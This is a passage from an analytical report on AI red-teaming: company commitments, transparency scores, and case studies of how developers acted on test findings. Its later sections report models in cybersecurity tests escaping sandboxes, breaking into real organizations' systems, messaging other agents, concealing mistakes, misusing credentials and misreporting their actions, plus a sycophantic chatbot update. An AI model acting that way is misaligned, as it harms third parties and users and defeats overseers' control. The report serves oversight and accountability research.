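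Red-teaming can also be rewarding. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming*, asked 20 South Koreans who had faced prejudice for attending regional universities to look for the same prejudice in chatbots. They felt stressed and thought more negatively about their own group, but they also felt more capable and believed they were protecting others. They knew from their own lives which questions to ask. Each took part in a single session, and the researchers excluded applicants with certain symptoms of trauma, so the results may not apply to someone who does the work every week.

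### Do large American developers work this way?

None of these studies followed a red team at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta from planning to launch. The companies themselves describe their testing much more favorably. OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts to test GPT-4. Pendse and colleagues note that OpenAI emphasizes mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent in its account of external red-teaming. Anthropic measured the well-being of its crowdworkers and found that they felt positive about the tasks. Google made a short documentary about its red team, with more than a million views.

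All of these accounts come from the companies themselves, and they mostly cover invited experts, paid crowdworkers or a flagship team. We learn little from them about how an ordinary product team works shortly before a launch. Meta's red-teamers were less upbeat at DEF CON in 2024, where they asked the audience to "be kind to your red teams" because the job involves some of humanity's worst subjects.

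Some of the Chinese findings probably don't apply to these developers. A list of banned terms from government agencies is part of China's system for controlling speech, and American companies have no close equivalent. Many of the Chinese interviewees worked, mostly in small teams, on particular applications such as a shopping platform or a weather service, whereas large American developers build general-purpose models and can afford much bigger teams. The e-commerce engineer thought market leaders such as Microsoft and Baidu could spend more on security, while their competitors concentrated on catching up, though she had no inside knowledge of Microsoft.

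The pressure to launch is less specific to China. A late finding costs money in any country, so a manager in California has the same reason to hope the red team finds nothing. One tester told Zhang and colleagues that with so many features to review, "we're always overbooked". Ren and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people responsible for AI ethics struggled to make it a priority as a launch approached. Even a well-funded company can have too few staff for unpleasant work. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that couldn't keep up with disturbing messages from ChatGPT's users, although monitoring users is a different job from red-teaming.

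American companies can fall into checklist testing as well. A developer that ran only the same few hundred prompts before every launch would have the same problem as the Chinese testers, even if its prompts were different. Microsoft appears to do much more than this, judging by its account of its methods.

Research published in 2026 hasn't settled how red-teaming is done inside companies. Alvarado Garcia and Oguine reached people in eight countries, but few worked in industry, and Kim and colleagues' participants weren't company staff. Data & Society's 2025 interviews covered red-teaming more broadly. In November 2026, *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* reviewed 228 works on red-teaming but still had to rely on what organizations had chosen to make public. Gillespie and colleagues work at Microsoft Research but used no internal information from Microsoft, and they complained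 that outside researchers have little opportunity to study commercial red teams.

Late testing and pressure from managers therefore probably occur at some American developers, but nobody outside the companies can tell how common they are. The companies could reduce this uncertainty without revealing any attacks by publishing the date the red team first got access to a model, the launch date planned at that time, and any tests that managers stopped or ruled out.

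## How far do companies follow the guidance, and does the guidance cause it?

In July 2023, seven AI companies promised the White House that their own staff and independent experts would red-team their major new models. Eight more companies made the same promise that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The promise is older than all five playbooks and much less detailed, but researchers have checked company by company whether it was kept. There is little evidence on whether companies follow the playbooks' individual steps.

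### Checking the White House commitments

Red-teaming was the first of eight voluntary commitments in a three-page document. Companies were to pay significant attention to whether a model could help someone build biological, chemical or radiological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. They were also to examine how it used tools, whether it could copy itself, and whether it caused social harms such as bias. The document didn't specify how much testing was enough. It covered only models more powerful than the industry's best existing model in the July version, or the company's own best in the September version.

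Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage in the document. Two of the researchers independently scored all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. On average, companies met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, scored lowest, at 13%.

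The average of 53% is somewhat inflated because four of the indicators concern ways to identify AI-generated audio and images, and companies that made neither received full marks for them. Without those four, the average would be about 47%. The average for the red-teaming commitment alone was 35%.

The individual scores show where evidence was missing. The table separates the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of advanced AI, from the other ten companies.

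| Public evidence that the company… | Forum members (of 6) | Other companies (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| red-teamed with its own staff | 6 | 1 |
| red-teamed with outsiders | 4 | 4 |
| red-teamed for all the promised risks | 2 | 0 |
| published results of adversarial tests | 3 | 2 |
| set up bounties or contests for finding flaws | 3 | 1 |
| included AI in an existing bug bounty program | 6 | 1 |

Only OpenAI and Anthropic were credited with covering all the promised risks. Amazon described several rounds of red-teaming for safety, security, privacy and fairness, but Wang and colleagues found no sign that it had tested for self-replication or the effects of tool use. They don't mention those two risks in their brief explanation of Anthropic's score either, so they may not have been equally strict with every company. The last two rows of the table together cover the commitment on third-party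 reporting, under which companies reward outsiders who report weaknesses. Companies averaged 34% on that commitment, and eight scored zero.

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company did nothing. Adobe said it red-teamed its image generator, Firefly, but scored zero because it was unclear which risks the tests covered. IBM scored zero on all three red-teaming indicators but received a point for publishing the results of adversarial tests. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept its promise to red-team and still scored zero because it said nothing about it.

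The scores can also be too high, because a company received a point for describing its red-teaming and the researchers couldn't check how thorough the tests were. The study is best read as a measure of how much of the promise an outsider could confirm. That matters for accountability in itself, because a forum in Bovens's sense can't question or judge tests it doesn't know about.

### The picture in 2026

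The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a newer comparison from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. Seven experts graded nine developers on evidence collected up to June 3, 2026. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The risk assessment grades are more useful here than the overall grades, which also cover matters that have little to do with testing, such as military contracts and whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence. For risk assessment, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each received a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−, while Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The top three had documented their tests, worked with outside testers and examined versions of their models that don't refuse harmful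 requests. But the reviewers found that almost no company had independent experts check the quality of its safety evaluations. OpenAI and Google DeepMind paid their external testers, which limited the testers' independence. OpenAI also disclosed that its own staff had been using the model widely for some time before external testing ended.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that companies control most of the evidence, so its reviewers can't easily tell poor practice from poor disclosure. By one measure, disclosure has declined. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they reveal about their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, and Meta's fell from 60 to 31.

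Some of that decline comes from changes in method. The researchers revised the indicators, added new companies, and had to gather the information themselves for six developers, including Anthropic. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) likewise advises reading the drop with the new criteria in mind. But some companies had also stopped disclosing certain information. Wan, Klyman and colleagues found that developers usually report evaluations of a model's risks, but often with too little detail about methods for an outsider to repeat the evaluations.

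IBM received 95 points, the highest score in the index's history, even though Wang and colleagues had given it zero for red-teaming. The two studies cover different periods and measure different things. A developer can be very open about its training data and computing power without showing that anyone has seriously attacked its model. The studies also aren't fully independent, because Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both.

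### Late and missing system cards

It is easier to check whether a company has published a system card at all. In late March 2025, Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet, without a system card. According to Fortune (2025), critics said this broke promises Google had made to the White House and, in 2024, at an international summit.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card that April, saying it was not a frontier model. The White House document partly supports this defense, since it covers only models more powerful than existing ones. But a business building a product on GPT-4.1 would have wanted to know how well the model resisted attack.

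xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, according to *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025). xAI had never signed the White House commitments, but it had signed similar ones at a summit in Seoul in 2024. These cases show that people could start using a model before anyone outside the company had a chance to examine its test results, but none of them proves that a company skipped its tests.

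A 2026 dispute concerned system cards that OpenAI did publish. Since January, a California law known as SB 53 has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI's framework, published in May, says the company will assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, found no such tiers in the system cards for the next three releases, ending with GPT-6 Astra in September. These details come from Forlini (2026), *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*.

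OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It had assessed the models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, and given Astra the highest rating for cyber risk. But according to the Midas Project, the older framework doesn't assess loss of control. This is a watchdog's allegation, not a legal ruling. OpenAI had clearly done a lot of testing, and the dispute is about whether it reported the results in the form it had promised.

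### Ordinary businesses

Most companies that use AI made no commitments to the White House, and evidence about them comes mainly from businesses with a commercial interest. In a 2025 survey by Applause, a software testing company, 33% of organizations used red-teaming when developing AI applications, according to ITPro's *Red teaming comes to the fore as devs tackle AI application flaws*. In the 2026 edition, Applause reported that 39% used people to red-team and 23% used automated tools. Some probably did both, so the share that red-teamed at all could be anywhere from 39% to 62%.

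These figures don't establish that red-teaming is becoming more common, because the two surveys may have used different questions and respondents. The 2026 respondents included members of Applause's own community of testers, who may work for organizations that test more than most. Applause also sells testing, so it has an interest in showing that companies need more of it.

Testing quality also varies. Applause's *The State of Digital Quality in Testing AI 2026* (2026) notes that some teams let developers look for flaws in their own work. About 10% of respondents had no dedicated budget for AI testing.

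*Education's AI Safety Blind Spot* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that only 6% of the education organizations surveyed by Kiteworks, a data security company, had red-teamed their AI. The survey covered 225 security, IT and risk leaders in ten industries. If each industry had the same number of respondents, 6% would be one or two people. Schools may well test very little, but the sample is too small for a reliable estimate.

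Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar gap more generally. More organizations are adopting responsible AI policies, but progress has been uneven and slower than the spread of AI. An organization may also have a policy that its staff never carry out, as some of the Chinese testers described.

### Influence or selection

Frontier Model Forum members averaged 74% on the White House indicators, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The gap was larger on the three red-teaming indicators, at 67% to 17%. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while those that signed in September averaged 45%. One possible explanation is that joining a peer group, or promising early, leads a company to test more.

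The two comparisons are almost the same, because all six Forum members were among the seven companies that signed first. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the average for the September group. One company is weak evidence, but its score gives no sign that early signing by itself went with better conduct.

Forum membership also raised the scores directly. Wang and colleagues treated it as evidence that a company shared information about risks, which was worth two of the 30 points. Without those two indicators, the gap would shrink from 34 percentage points to about 30.

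Much of the remaining gap probably reflects which companies joined. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, and all four had red-teamed AI systems before then. Joining can't have caused tests they had already run, though it may have led them to run more. Forum members also build some of the most powerful models, to which promises about weapons and self-replication apply most directly, and they have the resources to publish long reports. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories' business practices matched the commitments better.

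To separate influence from selection, researchers would need to know how much each company tested before it signed the commitments or joined the Forum, and they would need similar companies that did neither for comparison. Amazon and Meta could be useful cases because they signed the commitments in July 2023 but joined the Forum in May 2024. If they had expanded their red-teaming after joining, and comparable companies outside the Forum had not, the Forum's influence would be a plausible explanation. Wang and colleagues scored each company only once, so their data can't show whether this happened.

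The Transparency Index provides better evidence that outside pressure can change what companies do. The average score rose from 37 in the first edition, in October 2023, to 58 in the second, in May 2024. For the second edition, researchers asked companies to submit reports and spent several months discussing them with staff. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators, and some set up internal procedures for preparing the reports. Companies wrote these reports for the index, so it almost certainly caused some of the disclosure.

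But the new information was mostly about labor, computing power and rules for users, not red-teaming, and the average fell again the following year. The index made companies disclose more for a time, but we still have no comparable evidence that a promise or a published guide has made a company test more.

### How a guide could change practice

Companies can ignore a guide, so it changes practice only if somebody wants the testing done. The people who might want it have different amounts of power.

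Competitors can set norms for each other. The Forum has published technical reports on how to put safety frameworks into practice, and its members have a reason not to look worse than one another. The five members covered by the 2025 Transparency Index all ranked in the middle. Wan, Klyman and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid ranking very low but have little incentive to be highly transparent.

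Such a norm can also weaken. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally if their models approached dangerous thresholds. In some cases, a pause now depended on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets the findings as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a durable replacement. These promises concern pausing development, not red-teaming, but companies could apply the same reasoning to an expensive test that competitors have stopped running.

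Large customers have more direct power. A bank, unlike a person using a free chatbot, can refuse to license a model until the developer explains how it tested it, and can write a right to see the results into the contract. The three most transparent developers in 2025, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which fits this explanation. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the gap between business-focused companies and the others was widest for information about how they build their models, where the business-focused companies earned around five times as many points. However, that category covers data and computing power, so the scores don't show that customers demanded red-teaming. Amazon also sells mainly to businesses but finished in the middle of the ranking.

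Free tools such as Microsoft's PyRIT make testing cheaper and may make small companies more likely to follow a guide, because the software does part of the work. But these tools mostly help people who have already decided to test.

Cyber insurers could give companies a financial motive to red-team. They already ask applicants about precautions such as multi-factor authentication, and they could ask about red-teaming too. Before lowering premiums for it, they would want evidence that companies that red-team well have smaller losses. Developers rarely publish results precise enough to compare, so insurers might have to rely on a simpler question, such as whether a company has done any red-teaming at all, and a shallow test would then lower the premium as much as a thorough one.

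A formal standard would help both insurers and customers, because it is much easier to write a contract that requires a company to meet a standard than one that requires good judgment. The playbooks aren't yet precise enough to use in contracts, since they have no common pass mark. NIST might have supplied more of the detail if it had finished the work it began in 2023.

Regulators can make guidance mandatory, and companies may start to change before the rules apply. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks as deadlines in US and European law approached. The timing suggests the law had some effect. The evidence from Europe's voluntary code of practice for AI developers is weaker. Its signatories scored slightly higher in the Transparency Index than other developers, but mostly because they disclosed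 more about matters such as rules for users. As with the Forum, the more open companies may have been more willing to sign.

### How penetration testing became a requirement

In computer security, a recommended test can become routine. Any business that handles payment card data must meet the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which the major card networks created. The standard requires many of these businesses to run a penetration test at least once a year and after any significant change to their systems. They must also fix exploitable weaknesses and test again to confirm the fixes worked.

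Card networks impose PCI DSS through contracts with banks, which pass it on to the shops and websites whose payments they process. It is not itself a law in most places, but a business that refuses to comply can face higher costs or lose the ability to accept cards. The networks and banks had a strong reason to insist on compliance, because they bear part of the cost of card fraud.

European finance, by contrast, moved from an optional framework to a legal requirement. In 2018, the European Central Bank published TIBER-EU, a framework for testing financial firms with attacks modeled on real threats, which national authorities could choose whether to adopt. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, normally requires firms selected by authorities to undergo such a test at least every three years. The tests take place on live systems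 and cover critical or important functions, so they could include a bank's AI assistant if it supports one of those functions.

The voluntary framework, TIBER-EU, was still useful because regulators based the detailed rules on it when the EU made the tests compulsory, and testers and banks already had experience with the method. In both cases, security testing became routine only when good published instructions were backed by an organization that could penalize a business or shut it out of a market. AI playbooks might likewise have their greatest effect by giving a future regulator or large customer something workable to require.

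AI red-teaming would be harder to require than penetration testing under PCI DSS, which protects one kind of data, because an AI developer may have to test for anything from weapons advice to bias. Compulsory testing can also become a formality. A shop that needs a penetration test only to satisfy its bank has little reason to hire the tester most likely to find something. A requirement can ensure that a test takes place, but the test's quality depends on how precise the rule is and who checks the work.

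### Promises as signals

Some scholars think the main purpose of red-teaming is to reassure people. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, start from the fact that testing can't prove a model safe. They compare this to testing ordinary software, where even a simple program can run in too many ways to test them all. Users who can train a model further can also undo its safeguards, sometimes with fewer than 100 examples.

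Developers therefore can't offer the guarantee that the public and policymakers want. Spelda and Stritecky argue that red-teaming and safety announcements serve as a substitute. They borrow the idea from research on migration and terrorism, which describes how officials use visible risk-management routines to make their security claims believable. In their view, AI companies do something similar, which helps them keep selling systems that they can test only imperfectly.

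The technical part of this argument is sound, but the claim about what red-teaming is for is harder to establish. Spelda and Stritecky draw on technical research and companies' public statements, which can't show how much testing the companies would do without outside scrutiny. A test can also be useful without providing a guarantee. If a bank finds and fixes 50 flaws in its assistant, its customers are safer, even though the bank can't prove that no others remain.

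Some companies' accounts of the White House commitments support the skeptics. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information with other companies and governments by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its bug bounty program without saying whether the program covered AI. The researchers gave neither company credit for these claims, and they warn that a public promise can make a company seem to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing.

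The best reply is that a public promise gives critics a standard to measure companies against. Without the White House document, Wang and colleagues would have had no agreed list to score companies against, and Google's critics could have called the missing system card unwise but not a broken promise. There is some evidence that such scores are useful. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study of an older index that rates technology companies on their respect for users' rights. Its author reviewed internal documents, interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 campaign groups, and found that the index gave campaigners clear, newsworthy information they could use.

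Critics can hold companies to specific commitments more easily than to vague ones. Two researchers who scored companies on the White House commitments initially disagreed on nearly a quarter of the scores, partly because the commitments were so vague. But anyone can open a system card and see whether it contains a risk tier. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal, define the evidence that would show a company has met it, and require regular public reports. They also praise a web page where Anthropic lists its commitments and what it has done about each, a format that other developers could easily copy.

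Companies may not want to be so precise, though. California's law lets developers write many of the rules they must follow, as the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Forlini. It is much harder to show that a developer broke a promise to take risks seriously than a promise to give every model a numbered tier. Holding companies to their commitments makes the commitments more useful to critics, but it also gives companies a reason to write vaguer ones next time.

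## What do companies do with what red teams find?

A red team can report a flaw, but someone else usually decides whether to fix it, delay the product or release it anyway. Companies rarely publish these decisions. Five cases from 2023 to 2026 became public because an employee complained openly, a company explained its own failure, or a newspaper saw internal emails. Four of the five involve OpenAI. The people who first noticed a problem weren't always on a formal red team, and some of the tests were scored evaluations rather than open-ended attacks.

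### An engineer goes to the regulator

Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft, did not help build Copilot Designer, the company's image generator. The Decoder (2024) reports that he volunteered to look for its weaknesses in his spare time. He found that it could produce disturbing pictures that nobody had asked for. Given only the words "car accident", it sometimes added a sexualized image of a woman, according to ABC 17 News' *Microsoft engineer sounds alarm on AI image-generator to US officials*.

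Windows Central's *Demons, Darth Vader mutilating babies, and sexualized women next to car crashes* reports that Jones warned Microsoft in December 2023. The public could already use the tool, so managers had to decide whether to withdraw it. Jones later wrote that he had repeatedly urged Microsoft to withdraw it until better safeguards were in place, and that the company refused. He also alleged that Microsoft's lawyers had blocked his attempts to warn the public, according to Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter*.

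After three months of this, Jones went outside the company. He met US Senate staff in February 2024, and on March 6 he wrote to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency (Fortune, 2024). He posted the FTC letter on LinkedIn. The broadcaster CNBC, which broke the story, generated similar images, which confirmed the flaw but not his account of how managers had treated his warnings.

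The Decoder found that some of the prompts later stopped working and that the tool refused to draw children or teenagers as assassins with assault rifles. But it still produced images of violent car crashes and of Disney characters that could infringe copyright. Publicity probably hastened the changes, because Jones had already spent three months raising his concerns internally. They might have come anyway, since a Microsoft spokesperson told CNBC that the company constantly monitors and adjusts its filters. The changes were also modest. Blocking particular wordings doesn't stop a model from adding sexual content to an innocent request, and Microsoft had refused Jones's request to withdraw the tool. The FTC confirmed that it had received his letter but declined to comment further.

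### Testers' doubts about a flattering chatbot

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, gives an unusually frank account of how this happened.

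OpenAI had changed several things at once, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had limited flattery, since users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them.

Before launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares the results, people seemed to like it. But some of the experts who try out each model by hand said its behavior "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which OpenAI had no specific launch test for. OpenAI weighed the experts' vague unease against the good test results and decided to launch. It now describes this as "the wrong call".

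These experts were model designers, not red-teamers. OpenAI used red-teaming for its most advanced models and for risky new kinds of products. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users, while OpenAI used tests for deception and false statements mainly to track progress rather than to block launches. GPT-4o flattered users who weren't attacking it, so a process for stopping attackers was unlikely to stop this update.

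OpenAI didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, so the public found out by using the chatbot. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday, April 27, user feedback and the company's own monitoring had made the problem clear. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

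OpenAI promised to treat deception, false statements, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even if it couldn't measure them precisely and users liked the model. It also promised to test for sycophancy and give hands-on testing more weight. This is a substantial change, since a tester's judgment could now outweigh a good score. But in its account, OpenAI doesn't identify who approved the launch or explain how strong a tester's objection must be. Experts may feel that something is slightly off about many models that turn out to be fine. Unless OpenAI publishes how often that happens, outsiders can't tell whether it dismissed a clear warning or made a reasonable guess that proved wrong.

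### Tests that reached real systems

Developers test whether a model could help criminals by having it attack simulated computer networks, often with its usual safeguards switched off. In 2026, models in several of these tests broke into the systems of real organizations. In these cases, developers urgently had to decide when to stop the test, well before any decision about releasing the model.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team first noticed an AI agent leaving messages for other agents and reaching the internet without permission. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and security staff closed some of the gaps. But the leaders of that response didn't know about the messages or what they meant, and the tests resumed. Within days, the models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and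 datasets, while looking for the answers to their test.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. OpenAI's staff began shutting down the tests after a security alert on July 19. They linked the tests to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day, and the company disclosed its role on July 21. OpenAI had a system for monitoring models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company estimates that the system's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

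OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Staff began the review on July 23 and stopped all cybersecurity tests that day. By the next day, they had found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organizations' systems, the earliest in April. Anthropic notified the organizations on July 27 and told the public on July 30. The two organizations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

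In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment, which added a fourth incident from January. Staff had found it while assembling records for an outside review by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. Anthropic had discovered the other three incidents because a competitor disclosed its own.

The assessment also corrected Anthropic's first explanation. In July, the company had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehavior by the models, because the models had been told there was no internet access and somebody had left a connection open. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models tended to disregard evidence that the systems were real, and had acted recklessly to complete their task. It regretted making strong claims about a model's beliefs based on what the model had written. It also acknowledged that its pre-release tests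 had given no warning of misbehavior this serious.

The quick disclosure was still worthwhile, because it warned the victims and encouraged other developers to look for similar incidents. But the first explanation also made Anthropic's models look better than the second did, and only the company had the evidence to challenge it. METR's investigation gives outsiders a way to check the second explanation. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks, can be extended, and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information.

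Outside testers made mistakes too. Their independence may make them more willing to report bad results, but it doesn't make their test environments secure. Irregular, which built the tests in all four of Anthropic's incidents, had also left an internet connection open in a test of OpenAI's models, and a model broke into a real website. Irregular notified OpenAI on July 29. AISI, whose test of Claude Mythos 5 had also gone beyond its limits, told OpenAI on August 3 that GPT-5.6 Sol had taken two unauthorized actions during the same series of tests. AISI had detected unusual data transfers on July 28 and contained the activity within about an hour. OpenAI (2026) disclosed both incidents on August 4.

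Both developers have since changed how they run dangerous tests. OpenAI says it is introducing clearer rules on which teams must respond to a warning, who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, then asked testing organizations to commit to a set of practices. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists them:

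- Testers should normally cut the test environment off from the internet, and check that they have done so before each evaluation.
- They should confirm that the task is possible, because a model with an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around the limits.
- They should tell the model exactly which systems and actions are off limits.
- They should monitor the model continuously and end any test that goes beyond its limits.

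The playbooks had largely left each organization to work out these details. Many security experts told Axios that basic controls could have prevented a number of the incidents. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that OpenAI disclosed another escape in late September and paused training for the second time in three months. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that disabled safeguards and too little red-teaming may have contributed to some of the recent incidents, though he didn't name one.

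### How soon to tell the public

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident soon after understanding it, but did not promptly disclose another. On September 4, 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers that had long been dormant. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had been writing to outside websites and that it had not told the public, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

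Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI had signed a European Union code of practice with deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but a wiki full of agents' messages didn't clearly fit either category.

On September 16, OpenAI set itself deadlines for publicly reporting misbehavior by models, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). Any employee can flag a suspected case for the safety and alignment teams to review. OpenAI promises to report a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, which usually involve other organizations, will take longer, and legal or security obligations can delay the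 details. OpenAI also disclosed six more incidents that day, the earliest from the previous October. In these incidents, models had, for example, concealed mistakes or tried to use login credentials they had no permission to use.

These deadlines make it harder for OpenAI to wait for a convenient moment to disclose an incident, and bring it a little closer to the obligation that Bovens describes. But OpenAI still decides whether an incident qualifies and which deadline applies, and because the procedure is voluntary, there is no legal penalty for lateness. Kai Chen, a research lead at the company, told Fried and Sabin that OpenAI had acted voluntarily because the industry has no common disclosure standard.

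Employees who want to disclose an incident but are overruled can appeal to senior leadership. This helps if a middle manager is blocking disclosure, but it is less useful if senior leaders are. Two employees had already appealed to senior leaders.

### Warnings that reached the top

Months before the Hugging Face incident, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives because they worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The New York Times saw the messages and published its story on September 29, 2026, which The Straits Times reprinted as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives told the employees that testing had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. According to The Straits Times' summary, OpenAI replied that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported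 issues. This general reply doesn't address what the executives did about the emails.

The employees had identified a real weakness: OpenAI later acknowledged that its reasoning monitor hadn't covered the tests that led to the break-in. If the executives had extended the monitor to those tests, security staff might have had time to intervene. But OpenAI's estimate of more than a day's warning is for its current monitor, and an earlier version might have missed more.

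The emails also suggest that OpenAI's August account of the incident was incomplete. OpenAI attributed the problem partly to the leaders responsible in July not knowing what the internal team had seen in May, which better rules for passing on warnings would help fix. But the two employees did reach the executives, and the release schedule got in the way, much as some of the Chinese testers described. For such cases, a company needs a rule that requires a specific response, so that a busy executive can't put it off. OpenAI has since adopted one, which requires reasoning monitors on all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

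### The model OpenAI held back

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The launch had been due in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less reliable than its predecessor at staying within what users had authorized and at reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

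These faults are serious in an agent because the longer it works alone, the more chances it has to exceed its permissions, and a false report makes that harder to notice. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) says that people expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

This case is the strongest evidence that internal testing can stop a release. OpenAI gave up an imminent launch because of what its own tests found, before any customer had used the model. No developer withheld a model in the six earlier exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied. OpenAI had less to lose, however, because it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other models the week before. The same decision would have been harder for a company with only one product ready to sell.

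Outside experts welcomed the decision but disliked how much depended on OpenAI's goodwill. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford wanted independent oversight and a way to find out how companies make such choices. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not fix the underlying problem. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called for enforceable rules led by governments. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found the debate odd, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. But Baronchelli added that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely this model was to cause harm.

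In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI with taking its responsibilities seriously but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make this decision. A company that can withhold one model on its own authority can also release the next, and the public would have no better way to check that choice.

### Rules, discretion and exposure

The timing of each company's response gives some indication of what prompted it.

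| Case | First known warning | Main response | What came just before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Designer | December 2023, from Jones | Some prompts stop working, around March 2024 | Letters to the FTC and the board, and press coverage |
| GPT-4o update | Before launch, from expert testers | OpenAI withdraws it, April 28, 2025 | Complaints and other signals after launch |
| OpenAI's cybersecurity tests | Late May 2026, from an internal team | OpenAI begins stopping the tests, July 19 | A security alert, after Hugging Face's announcement |
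| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | None known | Anthropic stops the tests, July 23, 2026 | OpenAI's disclosure |
| Emails about monitoring | Months before July 2026 | OpenAI makes monitoring compulsory, by late August | The Hugging Face incident |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Before launch, from alignment tests | OpenAI cancels the release, September 2026 | The test results |

Outside exposure was probably the main cause of the changes at Microsoft, and it certainly prompted Anthropic's review. It also pushed OpenAI to promise disclosure deadlines, since the promise came the day after outsiders published the wiki episode. But exposure works slowly, usually after somebody has been harmed, and it depends on an employee willing to risk a career or on outsiders who happen to look in the right place.

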